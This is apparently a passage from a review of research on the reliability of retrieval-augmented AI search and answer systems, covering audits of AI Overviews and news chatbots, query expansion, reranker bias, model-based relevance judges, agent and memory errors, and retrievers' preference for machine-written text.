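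The AI company Oumi, which created HallOumi, found a similar gap on simpler questions. It tested overviews from early 2026, when they ran on Google's Gemini 3 model, using 1,609 factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by the cited pages, because many added facts that those pages did not back. The 91% figure doesn't measure whether those added facts were true.

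Google's AI Overviews were more accurate with Gemini 3 than with Gemini 2, but harder to verify. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the links did not fully support 37% of correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3.

### News questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, including "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default at the time, and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Journalists made judgements that software comparing claims with pages does not, such as whether a source is a comedy programme.

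A total of 271 journalists rated the answers without being told which assistant had written each one. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. For accuracy, "significant" meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. The sourcing category included answers that gave no sources, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers.

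Gemini raised the total considerably because 76% of its answers had significant issues, mainly with sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact. It linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

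The test conditions differed from ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally try to block AI companies from reading their sites lifted those blocks for the test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, which describes an audit of six chatbots, notes that a company that obeys the BBC's restrictions will cite the BBC less, however good its search is. Lifting the blocks may therefore have made the assistants look better than they would in normal use.

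The choice of questions also mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of those about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. The rate also varied between broadcasters. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions, while the BBC found them in 37%. The journalists knew the subjects well, but their employers had an interest in the result, since the EBU was pressing AI companies to change how they use its members' reporting.

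The BBC's figure had been 51% in an earlier round, so the assistants seem to have improved, but newer products still make many factual errors about the news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections, found at least one verifiable error in about 30% of responses. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude also had the best average score for source quality, which again suggests that good sources do not guarantee a correct answer. Forum AI counted small mistakes, such as a wrong date, while the EBU study's 20% covered only serious accuracy problems, so the 30% does not mean that accuracy has worsened since that study.

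### The same question on another day

An audit that asks each question once can miss errors that come and go. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

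The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But some gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. A person who asked only once could not have noticed the inconsistency.

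Xu and colleagues also compared successive results for the same query, since many of their queries trended on more than one day. When an overview appeared both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%. On average, the two overviews shared about 16% of all the pages that either one cited. These changes are not necessarily errors, since the same facts can be worded differently and the news can change between searches. But someone who repeats a search to check an answer will probably get different text and different links.

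The overall rate was much more stable than the individual overviews. Weighting every distinct query equally, regardless of how often it trended, raised the share of supported claims only from 88.97% to 89.11%. A large audit can therefore describe a product fairly well without predicting what any one user will see.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers were among the first companies to market RAG as a way to prevent hallucination, and some promised "hallucination-free" citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of their products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a test to suit its results. Each product hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

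These results cover products from the first half of 2024. They show that the advertising was wrong then, but a lawyer cannot use them to determine how often the current versions fail.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these results and conclude, for example, that AI Overviews are more reliable than news chatbots.

| Study | Questions | What it counts | Judge | Result |
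|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Claims | Grok 4.1 | 11% unsupported |
| Oumi | Short factual questions | Claims | HallOumi | 33% unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | Statements with a checkable citation | HallOumi, corrected using human ratings | 43% unsupported |
| EBU | News questions | Whole answers | Journalists | 45% with a significant issue |

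The first three rows all concern AI Overviews in 2026, yet the highest rate is about four times the lowest. Counting whole answers instead of individual claims can make an even larger difference. In the trending-search audit by Xu and colleagues, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Oumi found three times the rate of unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues did, but the two results are almost the same when whole answers are counted. The cited pages fully supported 43% of the correct overviews in Oumi's test and 42% of all overviews in the trending-search audit.

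Researchers also have to decide which statements to leave out. Agnoli and colleagues reported uncited factual statements separately. Counting them as unsupported would lower the uncorrected share of supported statements from 47.1% to about 33%.

Measured performance also depends on who judges the answers. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) developed an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and compared five language models with physicians in judging whether answers met certain criteria. The physicians judged that the answers met 77% of the criteria. GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 percentage points lower, while the larger open models were more lenient than the physicians.

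In another test, Ren gave several models 2,989 questions along with passages already known to be relevant. One of them was Qwen3.5-397B, a large model included for comparison. Ren then estimated in two ways how often its answers were unfaithful to the passages. With one set of instructions, **the same answers had a rate of 0.97% by the first method and 96.0% by the second.**

In the first method, a model called Lynx, trained to detect hallucinations, flagged suspicious answers. GPT-5 then reread those answers and kept only the ones that contradicted the passages or added an unsupported clinical claim. This left 29 answers, or 0.97%. The second method tried to account for hallucinations that Lynx had missed. GPT-5 reread 50 of the answers that Lynx had passed and found fault with nearly all of them. Ren applied this failure rate to all the others, which raised the estimate to 96.0%.

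Ren prefers the lower figure. The second method penalised long answers, because GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as unsupported whenever it was missing from the three passages supplied, and Qwen wrote the longest answers. The method also used a very small sample. But the higher figure still matters, because Ren's definition of an unfaithful answer includes any clinical claim that the passages do not support, even if it is true. The 96.0% is a poor measure of dangerous advice, but it would give a hospital good reason to worry if it wanted every sentence to come from its approved guidelines.

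### Outdated models and the missing human baseline

AI companies can object that audits describe products people no longer use, and this is most true of the legal study. It also applies to much of the EBU study, because ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before the report came out, although Gemini's had not. The objection is weaker for the trending-search audit from spring 2026, and weaker still for the medical audit from September. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the following year, which should keep its results more current. Newer models are also not better on every measure, as Oumi's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 shows.

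Another objection is that people and websites make mistakes too. The Decoder argues that what matters is whether users end up with more correct information than they would have had without AI Overviews. None of the error rates above measures this. The EBU acknowledges that all news organisations occasionally make the kinds of errors it studied, but its journalists rated only the assistants' answers. Magesh and Surani compared the legal tools with GPT-4 but not with lawyers.

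The two audits of AI Overviews used ordinary search results only to compare the quality of the sources. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews cited more credible websites, while Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited for health questions scored slightly worse on four of six measures. Neither team tested what a person would have concluded from reading the ordinary results.

The lack of a human baseline matters less for citations than for accuracy. A link beside a sentence implies that the page supports the sentence, so readers are misled when it doesn't, whether or not human writers make the same mistake. A fair comparison of accuracy would have people answer the same questions using ordinary search, and have the same judges rate both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

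## How do a model's errors enter the search step?

The audits of deployed systems could seldom separate search errors from writing errors, and this has become harder because language models now do much of the searching. In the 2020 design by Lewis and colleagues, the generator ran only after the search was finished. Many systems now use a language model to write the query, reorder the results and decide whether to search again. Developers also use one to judge whether a new search component is better than the old one. A mistake in any of these tasks can change which documents the generator receives.

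### Searching with an invented answer

*Query expansion* adds text to a query to bring its wording closer to that of the pages that answer it. In the version called HyDE, which Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, a language model first writes a passage that answers the question, without looking anything up. The system then searches for real passages that resemble the invented one. If the model writes N passages, the search vector is the average of their vectors and the question's own:

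$$v = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(\hat d_k) + f(q)\Big]$$

Here q is the question, each d̂ₖ is an invented passage, and f is the encoder, which turns text into vectors.

Gao and colleagues knew that the passage could contain false details. They expected the encoder to filter these out, because compressing a whole passage into one vector should keep its subject but lose the details. Their evidence for this was indirect, namely that HyDE improved search. On one set of web queries, it raised the NDCG@10 score from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100. This score rewards a system for placing the most relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

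The filter can fail when an invented detail matches something else in the corpus. Suppose the model has no information about the town and writes, "The pool opens at 7 on Sundays for early-morning lane swimming." The council offers no lane swimming on Sundays, but the corpus includes its page about weekday lane swimming. When the model writes one invented passage, each stored page's score is the average of its similarity to the question and its similarity to that passage. The numbers here are made up.

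| Stored page | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the invented passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday timetable | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Weekday lane swimming | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A search using only the question would have ranked the timetable first. With the invented detail about lane swimming, the search ranks the wrong page first, and the generator may then report weekday hours and correctly cite that page as the source.

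A model that already knows the answer will write a passage much closer to the right page. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether this explains HyDE's success. They tested HyDE and a similar method for keyword search on three collections of claims to be fact-checked. They separated the claims into those for which the generated text contained a sentence that followed from the official evidence, and the rest. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages for claims checked against Wikipedia, HyDE found 40% of the evidence for the first group and 23.4% for the second. Without HyDE, the search found 26.8% of the evidence across all claims. The pattern was broadly the same for seven models.

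That comparison has a weakness because the 26.8% covers every claim, and the claims the model knew little about may have been harder to search for anyway. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*. They sorted questions by whether the model could answer them unaided, then compared searches with and without expansion within each group. On questions people had typed into Google, expansion with an answer generated by Llama 3 8B raised a vector retriever's score by 2.5 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 2.3 when it did not. A keyword retriever's score rose in both cases, by 9.4 and 7.4 points. On another set of web queries, the same expansion lowered the vector retriever's score by 8.2 points when the model knew the answer and by 14.1 when it did not.

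So prior knowledge accounts for part of the gain, and the rest depends on the retriever and the questions. Both studies used older models, and newer ones have more knowledge. But public training data doesn't cover a company's private files, which many RAG systems search. Rewording the question without answering it seems safer for those systems. In tests by Abe and colleagues, rewording helped less than a made-up answer when the model had the relevant knowledge, but did less damage when the model lacked it.

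Expansion can also narrow a search. Gao and colleagues assumed that each query had a single meaning. Abe and colleagues added keywords from Llama 3 8B to web queries with four or more subtopics. The score for the top ten results rose by 11.3 points, but the share of all relevant documents found in the top hundred fell by 17.4 points, from 58.8%. A developer who measured only the top ten would have missed this loss. They observed that expansion helped find documents for a query's popular meaning but not for its less popular ones.

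### Do rerankers treat groups differently?

*Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test for gender and geographic bias in language models used as rerankers. According to the survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), both these models and older neural rankers favoured queries associated with women and with Europe.

Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026), in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, compared six rerankers on Wikipedia articles. Three of them write out their reasoning before they score an article. The fairness measure was

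$$\text{AWRF} = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(d_L,\, d_q)$$

where d_L is the share of attention that each group receives in the ranking, with higher places counting for more. The target d_q combines each group's share of the relevant articles with world population figures. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, so a score of 1 means a perfect match.

Reranking usually made the results much more relevant, but fairness stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, about the same as after the first search. Reasoning made no clear difference. Samuel and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of the first search and partly to the models not having been trained to balance groups.

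The measure may be too coarse to show much else. The statistical test treated scores less than 0.05 apart as equivalent, and all the scores were within about 0.02 of each other. Even a ranking built from the human relevance labels scored only 0.352. Scoring each attribute separately did show differences. Starting from that ranking, the best reranker reached 0.968 for the alphabetical position of titles but only 0.829 for the part of the world an article was about. The text often does not mention a location, so a reranker that reads only the text has little information about it.

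A model can also favour a demographic group without knowing who wrote the text. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which three models repeatedly picked ten social media posts from pools of a hundred. The posts came from 1,000 people who had reported their age, race and other characteristics in a survey. Given only the text, the models over-represented authors aged 65 and above by 3.5 percentage points on average and under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 points.

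Much of the age bias can be traced to topic. The models strongly favored posts about news and social concerns, which made up 48.7% of the posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of those by people under 25. Telling the models who the authors were made little difference once they had the text and figures such as likes. But controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features reduced the typical association between group and selection by only about a third.

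This is indirect evidence about RAG, because the models were recommending posts and had no question to answer. A reranker's preferences unrelated to relevance can have more influence on which passages reach the generator when a broad question has fifty relevant passages than when only one passage plainly answers the query.

### When a language model marks the search results

To choose between two rerankers, a developer needs to know whether the passages they return are relevant. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many teams use a language model instead. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested how a language model judges passages ranked by another language model.

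They used 97 queries with passages that people had already labelled for relevance. They sorted the passages by those labels to build an "oracle" ranking, the best possible by human judgement, and made worse versions of it by swapping good and bad results. The table shows NDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for some of the rankings on the 2019 queries.

| Ranking | Scored with human labels | Scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
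|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash reranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle, top and bottom results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

By the human labels, both oracle rankings beat both rerankers. By Gemini's labels, both lose. RankT5 runs on a different and older model, so the effect goes beyond a model approving its own choices. Nor does a taste for machine-written prose explain it, since the judge gave no higher marks to passages that a model had rewritten. (Some vector retrievers do prefer such text, which is a separate problem.)

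The experiment is well controlled but somewhat exaggerates the effect. The oracle copies every quirk and mistake in the human labels, so it would probably score lower under any second judge, including a second group of people. If such a group marked the same passages, the results would show how much of the reversal is specific to language models.

A misreading shared by the reranker and the judge is dangerous because both do nearly the same task, estimating whether a passage answers a query. Suppose a new reranker mistakes a school pool's Sunday hours for the public pool's and moves that page to the top. If the judge makes the same mistake, the test score rises, the council installs the reranker and residents get the wrong hours. This last step is an inference, since Balog and colleagues measured scores and did not follow a faulty component into use. They also warn of a tighter loop, in which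 developers train a ranker on the judge's labels and so teach it the judge's mistakes.

High overall agreement between model and human judges gives only limited reassurance, because a few systems can still move far in the rankings. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared rankings based on model and human labels for systems entered in TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. Measured by NDCG, the rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.90 in each of five years, where 1 would mean an identical order, but most systems still changed places. Balog and colleagues recount a case from Clarke and Dietz in which an entry built to suit the automatic judge came fifth under that judge and 28th under human judges.

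### False conclusions that become queries

An *agent* here is a language model that plans its own searches, reads what comes back and decides what to look for next. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, describe the loop formally. The agent keeps a working memory M, which starts with the user's question. When it draws an intermediate conclusion c at step t, the software adds it:

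$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{c_t\}$$

The agent then chooses its next query based on everything in its memory M, which contains both the documents and the conclusion c. This step doesn't check whether c is true, so a mistaken conclusion can affect the query.

Suppose a resident asks whether the new pool will have baby swimming when it opens. The agent's first search returns a press release that says builders will finish in March, and the agent concludes that the pool opens in March. It then searches for "baby swimming March timetable" and finds the old pool's timetable for that month. Its answer, "Yes, on Tuesdays at 10", cites a genuine council page. The error occurred earlier, when the agent treated the building completion date as the opening date, and checking the answer against the timetable could easily miss it.

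Mishra and colleagues argue that such errors compound as the loop repeats, but their model shows only how this could happen. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured this compounding in "deep research" products, which search many times and write a long report. They broke each run into planned steps and claims, then used software to flag steps that relied on an earlier hallucinated claim. Across the five systems whose plans were visible, flagged steps made up between 0.2% (Perplexity) and 1.8% (Qwen) of all steps. The 100 tasks were chosen to provoke errors, and a quarter had no answer, so ordinary use may produce fewer.

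In the same runs, 22% to 32% of the claims were either unsupported or credited to the wrong source. Most bad claims, then, did not visibly steer a later step. But a low rate per step can still affect many reports. If a share p of steps build on a false claim, and errors strike each step independently, the chance that a run of n steps contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gemini's error rate was 1.1% per step. At that rate, a hypothetical 50-step run would have about a 44% chance of containing at least one error. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in a few bad runs.

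In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57% of the errors that seemed to lead to others came in the first third. The systems also made less use of later search results, even when those were more relevant, which reduces the chance that good evidence will correct an early mistake. These findings are observational. Zhan and colleagues linked claims partly by whether one followed logically from another, but one false claim can follow from another without being caused by it. A direct test would be to plant a false conclusion in half the runs and compare the queries that came next.

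### Notes saved from earlier conversations

An agent's working memory normally disappears when the task ends. Some assistants also keep long-term notes about a user and search them in later conversations, much as a RAG system searches documents. A false note can then affect many answers.

*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim et al., 2026) illustrates this with three items from a user's history: ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a friend took it for a headache and felt better, and the assistant should suggest common painkillers for headaches. The software may make an error at storage by turning the friend's story into a general note that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and dropping the warning. Or it may save all three items correctly, but when the user asks "Should I take ibuprofen?", the search returns the friend's story and the general advice and ranks the warning too low to include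 it. Both retrieved notes are true and on topic, but neither shows whether this user can safely take the drug.

The researchers examined 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems to see how often each stage fails. Retrieval accounted for 63.8% of the failures when the conversation contained the right answer. When it contained no answer and the system should have declined, 97.7% of the failures arose at storage, where the software had saved something invented, overgeneralised or weakly inferred. GPT-5.2 assigned the detailed labels, and human checkers agreed with 93% of them.

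The 97.7% figure depends partly on how failures were classified. The method assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong, so if a bad note came first, it did not count the generator's failure to decline. The "retrieval" group also includes cases where the right note reached the generator, but below a misleading one or among distracting ones.

A separate experiment gives more direct evidence about related but uninformative notes. When Ha and colleagues let their own system retrieve more notes per question, its average accuracy improved, but it got worse at declining questions that couldn't be answered from the conversation. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar fall in correct abstention when they allowed extra rounds of search.

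Ha and colleagues' system, MemGuard, keeps facts, events and rules in separate stores. Their tests suggest that mixing these types is only part of the problem. On one set of questions about personal histories, accuracy fell from 76.3% with a single shared store to 69.7% with separation alone, apparently because separation scattered evidence that belonged together. Choosing which stores to search for each question raised accuracy to 74.2%, and following recorded links between notes raised it to 79.4%.

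More accurate notes did not guarantee more accurate answers either. On a test of memory hallucination, MemGuard's stored notes were 89.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system. Yet 16.3% of its final answers were hallucinated, compared with 15.2% for MemOS, whose notes were less accurate. MemOS used a stronger language model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the notes from that of the model reading them.

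## Do search systems favour text written by language models?

Many retrievers rank text written by language models above human-written equivalents, a tendency called source bias. Suppose a local listings site uses a chatbot to reword the council's swimming pool page and publishes the result with one opening time wrong. If the retriever ranks this copy above the original, the generator may repeat the error while correctly citing the copy as its source.

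### Two versions of the same passage

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named the problem and devised the test that most later studies use. The test uses pairs of passages with the same meaning, one written by a person and one by a model, so that a difference in rank could not come from a difference in content. The human-written passages came from SciFact, which has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers, and NQ320K, which has about 110,000 Wikipedia documents. Llama 2 rewrote each text, and ChatGPT also rewrote the SciFact abstracts. The changes were mostly small. In a definition of "allele", for example, "a given site" on a chromosome became "a specific location". The researchers did not give the models the test questions, so the rewrites could not be tailored to them.

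People who did not know which version was which then compared 50 pairs from each collection. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the question in every SciFact case and in 98% of the NQ320K cases. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, and they checked only 100 of the more than 100,000 rewrites. But retrievers also did about equally well whether they searched only the human versions or only the model versions.

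The preference appeared when Dai and colleagues put both versions into one corpus. The table shows how often each version of a relevant SciFact abstract came first in the results. For the remaining questions, an irrelevant abstract came first.

| System | Human version first | Llama 2 version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE (vector retriever) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
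| TAS-B (vector retriever) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (vector retriever) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5 (reranker, applied to the BM25 results) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

Keyword search favoured the human versions, perhaps because people also wrote the questions and tend to choose similar words. With ChatGPT's rewrites, however, the two versions tied at 24.3% each. All the vector retrievers favoured the model's versions. The reranker favoured them most strongly, even though it started with results from a keyword search that favoured the human versions.

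Dai and colleagues express each gap as a percentage of the average of the two scores. For TAS-B, the relative difference is −45%, with the minus sign meaning that the model's text did better. A gap this large can come from tiny differences in the retriever's scores, because the two versions are so alike that a tiny difference can decide which comes first. The test measures how often a retriever picks the model's wording when little else separates the passages. It does not show that a poor machine-written page would beat a good human one.

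### Measuring the preference

*Cocktail* (Dai et al., 2024) extended this approach to 16 datasets, most of them public human-written collections with a model-written counterpart added for each passage. They cover subjects such as web search, medicine, finance and fact-checking. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, used 14 of them, with a measure that counts the source of every passage in the top k results, whether or not it is relevant. Each rank i has a weight, and higher places count for more:

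$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

The measure is the human share of the total weight minus the model share:

$$\Delta\text{NDSR}@k = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in M} w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here H is the set of ranks in the top k that hold human-written passages, and M is the set that hold model-written ones.

The score runs from −1, when a model wrote every passage, to +1, when humans wrote every passage. For example, a top five might have model-written text at ranks 1 and 3.

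| Rank | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | 1.000 |
| 2 | Human | 0.631 |
| 3 | Model | 0.500 |
| 4 | Human | 0.431 |
| 5 | Human | 0.387 |

The weights add up to 2.949. The human share is 1.449/2.949, or 0.491, and the model share is 1.500/2.949, or 0.509. ΔNDSR@5 is therefore about −0.02, a very slight preference for model text. Three of the five passages were written by humans, but a model-written passage ranks first, where the weight is largest.

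Since the two shares add up to one, a value of −0.10 means that model text received 55% of the weight and human text 45%. Zero means equal treatment only because these corpora contain one model version for every human one. In a corpus that was 90% human, a retriever that ignored source would score about +0.8. This makes the measure hard to use on the open web, where nobody knows the proportions.

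### Do retrievers reward predictable text?

Dai and colleagues noticed that the rewritten passages had lower perplexity according to BERT, an older language model that many retrievers are built on. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this lower perplexity causes source bias, because retrievers give higher scores to predictable text, which is what language models write.

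They first tested this by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, which makes the text more predictable. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures and scored the results with ANCE. On all three datasets, versions with lower perplexity received higher relevance scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8. The same model wrote every version, so a general preference for machine-written text cannot explain the difference. However, the correlations are based on averages for each temperature, which remove most of the variation between passages, so perplexity may still have little influence on any one passage's score.

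The second test dealt with a complication: meaning also affects perplexity. A casual conversation is easier to predict than a research paper, for example, and it is also relevant to different questions. Wang and colleagues used a two-stage regression to remove this influence. The first stage predicts a passage's perplexity P only from its source S, which is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The second stage uses the predicted perplexity to predict the retriever's score R:

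$$P = \beta_1 S + \text{residual}, \qquad R = \beta_2 \hat{P} + \text{residual}$$

The human and model versions have the same meanings, so the predicted perplexity P̂ does not depend on meaning. The number of interest is β₂, the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. With only two sources, a regression of this kind reduces to a ratio:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\text{average score of model text} - \text{average score of human text}}{\text{average perplexity of model text} - \text{average perplexity of human text}}$$

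If model text scored 0.02 higher and its perplexity was 0.5 lower (both figures are invented), β₂ would be −0.04. A negative value means lower perplexity goes with a higher score.

Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ for six retrievers on three datasets. It was negative in 16 of the 18 cases, but statistically significant in only ten. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, it was significant for one of the six retrievers. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak, but note that even a small advantage can change the order of passages.

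The ratio also shows the main assumption, that source affects the score only through perplexity. If retrievers respond to some other difference between the versions, such as length, the calculation will still attribute the whole gap to perplexity, so the regression is better at measuring the gap than at identifying its cause.

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a retriever would respond to perplexity. BERT first learns to fill in hidden words, and engineers then train it further to match questions with passages. Each kind of training has a loss, a number that the training tries to reduce. Under certain conditions, the gradients of the two losses are related by

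$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{search}}}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}}{\partial d}$$

Here d stands for the passage's vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entries one by one. The word-prediction loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and the search loss is the negative of the relevance score. K contains only positive numbers, so a small change to the vectors that makes every word easier to predict also raises the relevance score.

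The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the averaged vectors of a question and its relevant passage point in exactly the same direction, and that the second round of training preserves the link between BERT's vectors and its word predictions. It also replaces a standard step in word prediction with a simpler, linear one. The proof shows how the two kinds of training could interact, but not that they do in a working retriever. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that source bias is inherent in retrievers built on models like BERT. If so, it should appear even in retrievers never trained on relevance labels.

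### Do relevance labels teach the preference?

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers with different kinds of training and found no general preference for text written by language models. Five were trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a question. Five were general-purpose embedding models, which turn text into vectors for many uses besides search. The other three were trained on unlabelled text.

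| Training | Preference across the 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| Relevance labels (ANCE, TAS-B, coCondenser, RetroMAE, DRAGON) | Model text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, significantly so in 61 |
| General-purpose (BGE, BCE, GTE, E5, M3E) | Mixed: GTE favoured model text on 13 datasets, BCE favoured human text on 12 |
| No labels (Contriever, E5-unsup, SimCSE) | Mixed: SimCSE favoured human text on 13 datasets, Contriever on 7 |

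Each of the five label-trained retrievers had an average ΔNDSR@5 between −0.10 and −0.12, so model text received about 55% of the weight. These retrievers date from 2020 to 2023, and Llama 2 produced the rewrites. When Huang and colleagues rewrote five of the datasets with the more recent Qwen3-32B, all five retrievers still favoured the model's versions on every dataset.

Comparing groups of retrievers does not isolate the effect of labels, because the groups also differ in other ways and some general-purpose models have learned from labelled search data too. Huang and colleagues therefore further trained the three retrievers that had been trained without labels, using MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant. Contriever's preference for human text then almost disappeared on MS MARCO's own test questions, falling from +0.280 to +0.012,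 and reversed on questions answered from Wikipedia, going from +0.186 to −0.038.

The extra training raised the number of combinations that favoured model text from 16 to 38 out of 42, across three retrievers and 14 datasets. Eight combinations shifted towards human text, but all eight had favoured model text before the training and still did afterwards, only less strongly. The training seems to have drawn the retrievers towards a similar, fairly mild preference for model text, whatever their initial preference.

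Labels could have this effect because the passages that people mark as relevant also differ from other passages in style. In MS MARCO, the marked passages have lower perplexity than the rest and use slightly more specific words. Model rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) found that the passages people mark as relevant are typically full overviews of popular subjects that make sense on their own. Fragments and passages on niche or very technical matters often receive no judgement. Retrievers trained on labels learned to favour the overviews regardless of the question, which made other passages harder to find even when they were relevant. The study was not about model-written text, but much of what chatbots write can fairly be described as full overviews of popular subjects.

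Training on labels works by contrast. The retriever sees a question with a marked passage (a positive) and some others (negatives), and learns to score the positive higher. For a question q, the ideal score for a passage d is

$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}(d\,|\,q)}{p_{\text{neg}}(d\,|\,q)} + C(q)$$

where p_pos and p_neg are the probabilities of meeting the passage among the positives and among the negatives. C(q) is the same for every passage and does not affect the order. Anything that is more common among positives raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the question. Suppose that 60% of positives but only 50% of negatives are smoothly written, and that they don't otherwise differ. A smooth passage then gains log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and a rough one loses about 0.22.

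Huang and colleagues found signs of this in the retrievers' vectors. They calculated the average shift from negative to positive passages and the average shift from human-written to model-written versions. On most datasets, the two shifts pointed in more similar directions than chance would explain.

The evidence that particular features of style explain the preference is much weaker. Across about 57.6 million pairs of questions and passages, the correlation between perplexity and the retriever's score was only −0.02 to −0.03. Specific wording had even less influence. Neither feature can account for much of the preference, so something else must also contribute.

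Length is one possible explanation for the preference for model-written text. The rewrites in Cocktail are usually shorter than the originals, and earlier research found that vector retrievers tend to favour short passages. To test this, Huang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write versions longer than the human originals. The label-trained retrievers still favoured the model's text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the number of significant results fell from 61 to 34. Length therefore seems to explain a good part of the measured preference, though a different model wrote the longer versions, and its style may also have affected the results. Huang and colleagues conclude that relevance labels plausibly contribute to source bias but are not its only cause.

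Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, independently reached a similar conclusion. Training on MS MARCO changed Contriever's relative difference from +20% to −26% on SciFact and from +18% to −23% on NQ320K. The results for their other retrievers are weaker evidence because the same training made those retrievers worse at search. One of them ranked a relevant passage first for 46% of SciFact questions before training and under 10% after.

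They also showed that the effect depends on which labelled passages a retriever is trained on. Training on the human-written NQ320K pushed all four retrievers strongly towards human text, with Contriever reaching +96%. After training on the Llama 2 version of the same collection, Contriever scored −50%. Part of this difference may arise because the training and test questions draw on the same documents, so the retrievers may have learned their exact wording. Even so, the results show that training on labelled passages does not always favour model text.

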